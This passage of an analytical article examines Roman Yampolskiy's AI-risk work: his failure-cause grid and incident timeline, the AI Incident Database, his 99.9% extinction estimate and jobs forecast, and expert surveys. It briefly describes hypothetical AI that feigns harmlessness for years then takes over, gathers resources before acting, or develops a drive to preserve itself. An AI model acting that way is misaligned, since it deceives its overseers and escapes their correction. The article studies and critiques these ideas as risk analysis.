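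| By mistake | Designers give an AI goals that conflict with human values | An AI misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People run an AI that they received in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a bit in an AI's memory |
| The AI itself | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own | An AI pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

The cosmic ray belongs under "Environment" because nobody intended the change or made a mistake, and under "After deployment" because the AI was safe when people began to use it. Yampolskiy imagined a system whose friendliness depended on a single bit. He admitted that such an accident was very unlikely, and competent engineers would not let so much depend on one bit.

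Yampolskiy considered deliberately harmful AI the most dangerous kind, because its designers can include every other type of fault. He argued that critics who expect accidental faults to disappear as the technology improves have no answer to this case. The grid does not show how likely each problem is, and it lists a signal from space in the same way as an ordinary programming error. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems fit more than one category.

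The grid has nevertheless been one of his more useful contributions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used it as the starting point for classifying the causes of risks, because the grid was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. One of the repository's examples, a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain, belongs under "On purpose" and "After deployment".

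### A timeline of failures

The following year, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) listed 16 AI failures that had already happened. The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.

To count as a failure, a mistake had to come from the intelligence that the system was designed to show, either while it was learning or while it was doing its job. Yampolskiy left out hacking and other deliberate causes, and included only the first case of each kind. He took most of the cases from news articles, blogs and Wikipedia. They include:

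- **1959:** The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, failed to solve real-world problems.
- **1983:** A nuclear early-warning system falsely reported an attack.
- **2015:** A robot for handling car parts grabbed and killed a man.
- **2016:** A program that played Go at world-champion level lost a game.

Yampolskiy did not apply his definition consistently. He excluded early deaths caused by industrial robots because they had nothing to do with the machines' intelligence, but he included the death in 2015. He also apparently counted a Go program's loss of one game as a failure, although it won the match, and elsewhere in the paper he presented that victory over the world champion as a breakthrough. He conceded that the list could be almost endless, depending on what one counts.

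He generalised from the list that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He predicted, for instance, that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways that human doctors would not. He also proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails, and added that anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer". Neither statement includes a time limit or a failure rate, so no evidence could contradict them. The prediction about doctors is more useful because people can check whether AI doctors make mistakes that human doctors would not.

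Yampolskiy later extended the collection in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) gives a clearer reason for including a case. A software failure is instructive to the extent that the software was applying intelligence, even in the narrowest sense, because a more powerful AI might fail in the same way. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) cites both Yampolskiy's work and the AI Incident Database, a larger collection.

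### The AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database as a searchable public record of harm caused by AI. The database began with more than 1,000 reports, often several about the same incident, such as the 18 about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes.

The AI Incident Database drew on cases that Yampolskiy had collected. McGregor named him first when thanking the people who had submitted incidents, and credited him with Incident 1, in which YouTube's app for children showed them inappropriate videos. *Incident 1* is dated 19 May 2015, and the 2016 timeline includes the same case, with a link to a news article from that day. It is unclear how many other cases came from the timeline. McGregor did not cite the timeline, but discussed lists by three other people as forerunners. He found the existing lists incomplete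 and hard to use.

Yampolskiy's grid has also indirectly influenced the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's incidents under MIT's categories. Incident 1 is labeled "AI", "Post-deployment" and "Unintentional". In Yampolskiy's grid it would be a mistake, but it could go in either the pre-deployment or the post-deployment column, because the filter was probably inadequate before its release and he listed design mistakes in both.

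### Are failures becoming more common?

Yampolskiy predicted that failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability, and wrote that his timeline already showed an exponential trend. Ten of the timeline's 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016, and none are from between 1983 and 2010. AI systems certainly failed during those 27 years, so the gap must come from how he found his cases. Recent failures are easier to find online. The list does not show increasing severity either, since the false nuclear alarm, potentially its worst case, is the third oldest.

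The AI Incident Database has far more cases but cannot settle the question. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists incidents 1153 to 1253, or 101 new incidents, for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup reports 108 more for the next three months, and the August 2026 roundup, which ends at Incident 1618, reports 148 for May to July 2026.

Atherton warned against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the latest 148 incidents concern Kosovo because he chose to search local news there. The batch also includes old cases, one from January 2020. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that incident collections depend on media coverage and voluntary submissions, and that definitions of an incident remain inconsistent.

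A count of failures also needs a measure of how much people use AI. McGregor's model was aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that figure requires data on passenger miles as well as crashes. If people use AI ten times as much and report five times as many failures, each use has become safer, provided they report the same share of failures as before.

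The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes closer to providing a denominator because it compares incident coverage with all AI news. Its news monitor held about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards in September 2026. These seemed to be getting more media attention, but their share of AI news had fallen. The falling share counts against the idea that danger is simply rising, although it could also result from journalists writing more about AI companies and their investors.

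The total number of failures has probably risen, if only because many more people use AI, but these figures don't show that any given use is more likely to go wrong. Yampolskiy has a stronger argument for his prediction about severity, since a more capable system can do more damage when it fails. The attack on Hugging Face is only one case, but no system on his 2016 list could have carried it out.

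## Public talks, the extinction estimate and the response

Yampolskiy expects AI's failures to become more severe as its abilities grow, and in interviews he extends this prediction to human extinction. News stories about the interviews tend to lead with either his estimate of a 99.9% chance that AI wipes out humanity or his forecast of 99% unemployment.

### From the book to the podcasts

In February 2024, Taylor & Francis promoted its book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* with a press release titled *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. In it, Yampolskiy warned of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe", meaning the development of superintelligence. He said the outcome could be either prosperity or extinction, and that people could make AI safer in proportion to their efforts even if it never became 100% safe.

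Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* opens by saying that companies and governments worldwide should stop developing AI, although Yampolskiy objects only to general superintelligence. The book publisher's opening lines were almost as sweeping. Yampolskiy told Courthouse News by email that a catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share human values by default.

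That June he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. The podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* opens with Fridman saying that engineers building AI usually put the chance of AGI killing everyone at 1% to 20%, and that Yampolskiy put it at "99.99 and many more nines percent".

By 2026 Yampolskiy was reaching audiences with no particular interest in computer science. That June, VladTV, a site that covers hip-hop and entertainment, published an interview with him, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, with the 99.9% figure in its headline. In October, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reported that he had given the same figure on another podcast, this time for the next hundred years.

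### The unemployment forecast

Yampolskiy made his forecast about jobs in 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* (Shibu, 2025) reported that he expected AGI by 2030, and that AGI would then take over most work done on computers and humanoid robots most physical work. *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) compared this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI might eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment up to 20%.

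Yampolskiy mainly argued that retraining works only while other jobs remain. He recalled that people used to tell struggling artists to learn to code, and later told coders to become prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. Then, he said, AI became better at that too. His example shows how quickly career advice can go out of date, but it does not show that nearly every occupation will disappear in five years. For that to happen, employers would also have to buy the machines, adapt their businesses to them and trust them.

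Yampolskiy made an exception for jobs in which people prefer a human, but he did not explain why these would make up only 1% of employment. Parents, for example, might want human teachers and childminders even if machines did the work equally well. The forecast has a date, so anyone can check it in 2030.

### What he asks for

Yampolskiy opposes developing general superintelligence until someone proves that a safety mechanism can work at any level of intelligence. He does not object to narrow AI, even if it far exceeds people at one task, such as predicting how proteins fold. He told Fridman that people can test narrow systems because they know what the right answers look like and which unusual cases to try, but that they don't know everything they should test for in a general system. He told UofL News that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits people want and might help cure ageing.

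The boundary of narrow AI is unclear. Yampolskiy considered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he spoke to Fridman, to be well beyond narrow AI, but agreed that it was not yet an agent. General-purpose chatbots therefore fall between what he clearly accepts and what he clearly wants to stop. In the press release he suggested classifying every AI as controllable or uncontrollable and considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. A regulator would need a test to classify systems this way. But he told Fridman that a test can reveal danger and never rule it out, so his standard, taken strictly, would leave a regulator unable to approve any general system.

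He also advised individuals to vote for politicians who understand the technology, stop paying for AI subscriptions and stop giving companies free training data. He even welcomed "pointless" regulation, because it would move money from computing to lawyers. In the same interview he told students that they would become obsolete if they did not use generative AI, and admitted that this was hard to reconcile with his previous answer. A student who boycotts AI is put at a disadvantage and barely slows the companies down, which is a good reason to rely on regulation instead.

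Yampolskiy's ethical argument is that AI developers are experimenting on eight billion people without their consent. He added that people cannot meaningfully consent, because nobody understands what they would be consenting to. This relies on his claims that advanced AI is unexplainable and unpredictable, which he has not fully proved. But a company has no right to impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone, and that objection holds even if the risk is unknown.

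### Where 99.9% comes from

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Reports of Yampolskiy's figure vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives it as 99%, citing a 2024 social media post, while Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* gives 99.999999%. Humanity's chance of escaping is one in a hundred on the lower figure and one in a hundred million on the higher. These chances differ by a factor of a million, so the two figures cannot come from one calculation and are best read as different ways of saying "almost certain".

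When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. People might keep the next few models safe, he argued, but the systems will go on learning, modifying themselves and meeting malicious users. Since nobody gets a second attempt after extinction, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a century.

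He supported this by pointing to the number of chances an AI has to fail. Extra effort might raise confidence in a system to 99.9%, but an AI that makes a billion decisions a second will make about three billion billion in a hundred years, so it will still go wrong at some point.

The argument is weak where it moves from a mistake to the death of everyone. Fridman called this step "a big leap". Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do, so a system able to affect all of humanity would do damage on that scale. But a system's abilities limit how much damage it can do, and a given failure may do much less. Yampolskiy's own example of dependence on software was that he sometimes can't fly for days after a power cut. The software that runs air travel could cause many deaths, but when it fails, it usually leaves people stuck at the airport.

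Another problem with the analogy is that a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, while no comparable law forbids a safe AI. Even if AI could not stay safe forever, that would not show that it must become unsafe within a hundred years.

Yampolskiy's claim that superintelligence is unpredictable also makes it hard to see how he can be 99.9% sure that it would kill everyone. He declined to describe how an AI would do this, arguing that squirrels planning to kill humans could never think of the methods humans would use. His best answer to this objection, which he gave to Courthouse News, is that most possible agents don't share human values. But developers do not pick an agent at random, so the estimate depends on how badly they choose.

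The figure's meaning also depends on whether it assumes that people build superintelligence. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences". If 99.9% is instead the overall chance of extinction this century, people have at most a 0.1% chance of holding back and surviving. Yet he told UofL News, "We still have a great chance to do it right." That is consistent with the estimate only if the estimate assumes that superintelligence has been built.

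Some arithmetic, which is not Yampolskiy's, shows how strong the claim is. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant r, the chance of extinction within a hundred years is 1 − (1 − r)^100.

| Risk each year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |

If the risk is constant, a 99.9% chance of extinction over the century implies an even chance in the first decade. But Yampolskiy told Fridman that a superintelligence might spend a decade or more gathering resources before it acted, so he could expect most of the danger to come later.

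### Other people's estimates

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put his P(doom) below 1% in 2023, according to Field. Field also cites the AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, published in 2024, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

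| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2026 | 99.9% | Extinction within a hundred years |
| LeCun, 2023 | Below 1% | P(doom) |
| Engineers, as described by Fridman in 2024 | 1% to 20% | AGI killing all humans |
| About 40% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Above 10% | Catastrophic outcomes from AI |
| Departing Anthropic researcher | Above 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years |

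These figures describe different events over different periods, so ranking them by size can mislead. A 10% risk per decade, if it continued, would compound to about 65% over a century. The Anthropic researcher's estimate may therefore be closer to Yampolskiy's than to LeCun's.

Like Yampolskiy, some other researchers are close to certain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, though it does not give a percentage.

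When UofL News asked whether other experts agreed with him, Yampolskiy pointed to open letters and to a 2023 statement signed by leading scientists. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures support his call for action but not his estimate, since someone who thinks the risk is 5% could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is 99.9%.

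### The disagreement with Yann LeCun

Fridman read Yampolskiy two arguments that LeCun had posted online. LeCun wrote that people build AI and so control what it becomes, and that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks.

Yampolskiy replied that people used to design AI by writing its rules by hand, but now grow it like a plant. Developers supply data and computing power, then test the result to find out what it can do, and they keep discovering abilities in models already in use. He agreed that open-source software has a good record, because many people can find and fix its faults, but he thought releasing AI agents openly would be like giving weapons to psychopaths.

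Fridman defended a gradual approach, in which small failures would alert people before a large one. Yampolskiy doubted that people would react. He compared accidents to vaccines, because people who survive an accident that kills 12 may conclude that AI is not so dangerous and carry on. Fridman said in 2024 that he had seen no significant damage caused by intelligent AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face two years later is a real case relevant to both arguments.

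Three business-school researchers, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, used Fridman's podcast to study why people disagree about AI risk. For the September 2026 version of their paper, *Why They Disagree*, they collected nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker had left unstated.

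This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for the premises underlying each disagreement. On average, 40% of these premises were about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about facts and 11% were about values.

The researchers use LeCun and Yampolskiy as their example for existential risk. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and the researchers write that the two men agree on the current state of the technology. They differ on whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether many good AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. LeCun expects, for instance, that everyone will have an AI assistant that, like a spam filter, blocks manipulative messages. Yampolskiy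 thinks defenders will eventually fall behind, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

The models labelled a third root disagreement as factual. LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy argued that this record is no guide to a disaster from which nobody recovers. This is closer to a disagreement about a forecast, because the two could agree on every event in the history of technology and still disagree.

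Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments extracted for the study, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. But the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues did not assess whether anyone's premises were true. Their finding makes the dispute look easier to resolve than a clash of values, because evidence can change a forecast. Yampolskiy's forecast is hard to test, however, because the evidence that would settle it might be the catastrophe itself.

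### Field's survey of experts

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Field emailed the questionnaire to 1,090 people, including many who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated the response rate at 10%. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts and grouped them using categories from Yampolskiy's classification of objections to AI safety.

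Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always turn off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Yampolskiy makes the same distinction between tools and agents in nearly every interview. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks.

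Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Respondents who knew more about the concept were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism.

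The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field gave respondents a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a limited test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

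People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply to the survey. It included about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements rather than estimating probabilities, so their answers cannot show how many experts share Yampolskiy's estimate.

Nothing in the paper links the survey to Yampolskiy's laboratory. Field's contact address is at the University of Louisville, which suggests a connection with the university, but the paper lists the Cambridge fellowship as Field's affiliation and acknowledges a mentor at the University of Denver.

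### Use by other scholars

Media attention is weak evidence of whether researchers find the work useful. Field used Yampolskiy's groups of objections much as MIT used his grid of causes: both adopted a classification without having to accept that control is impossible.

Economists have cited his conclusions more directly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) modelled how much a society should pay to avoid extinction by AI. They cite Yampolskiy's 2024 work as one of several sources suggesting that the risk may be much higher than they assume, which would make their results conservative. They also cite it for the view that people would not leave a more efficient technology unused for long, and so would come under pressure to hand decisions to AI. They did not test his impossibility argument.

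Growiec and Prettner's results nevertheless support Yampolskiy's policy. They found that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. This conclusion assumes a limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people, because without one a large enough gain could justify the risk. Given such a limit, the case for not developing this AI can hold even at a risk far below Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%.
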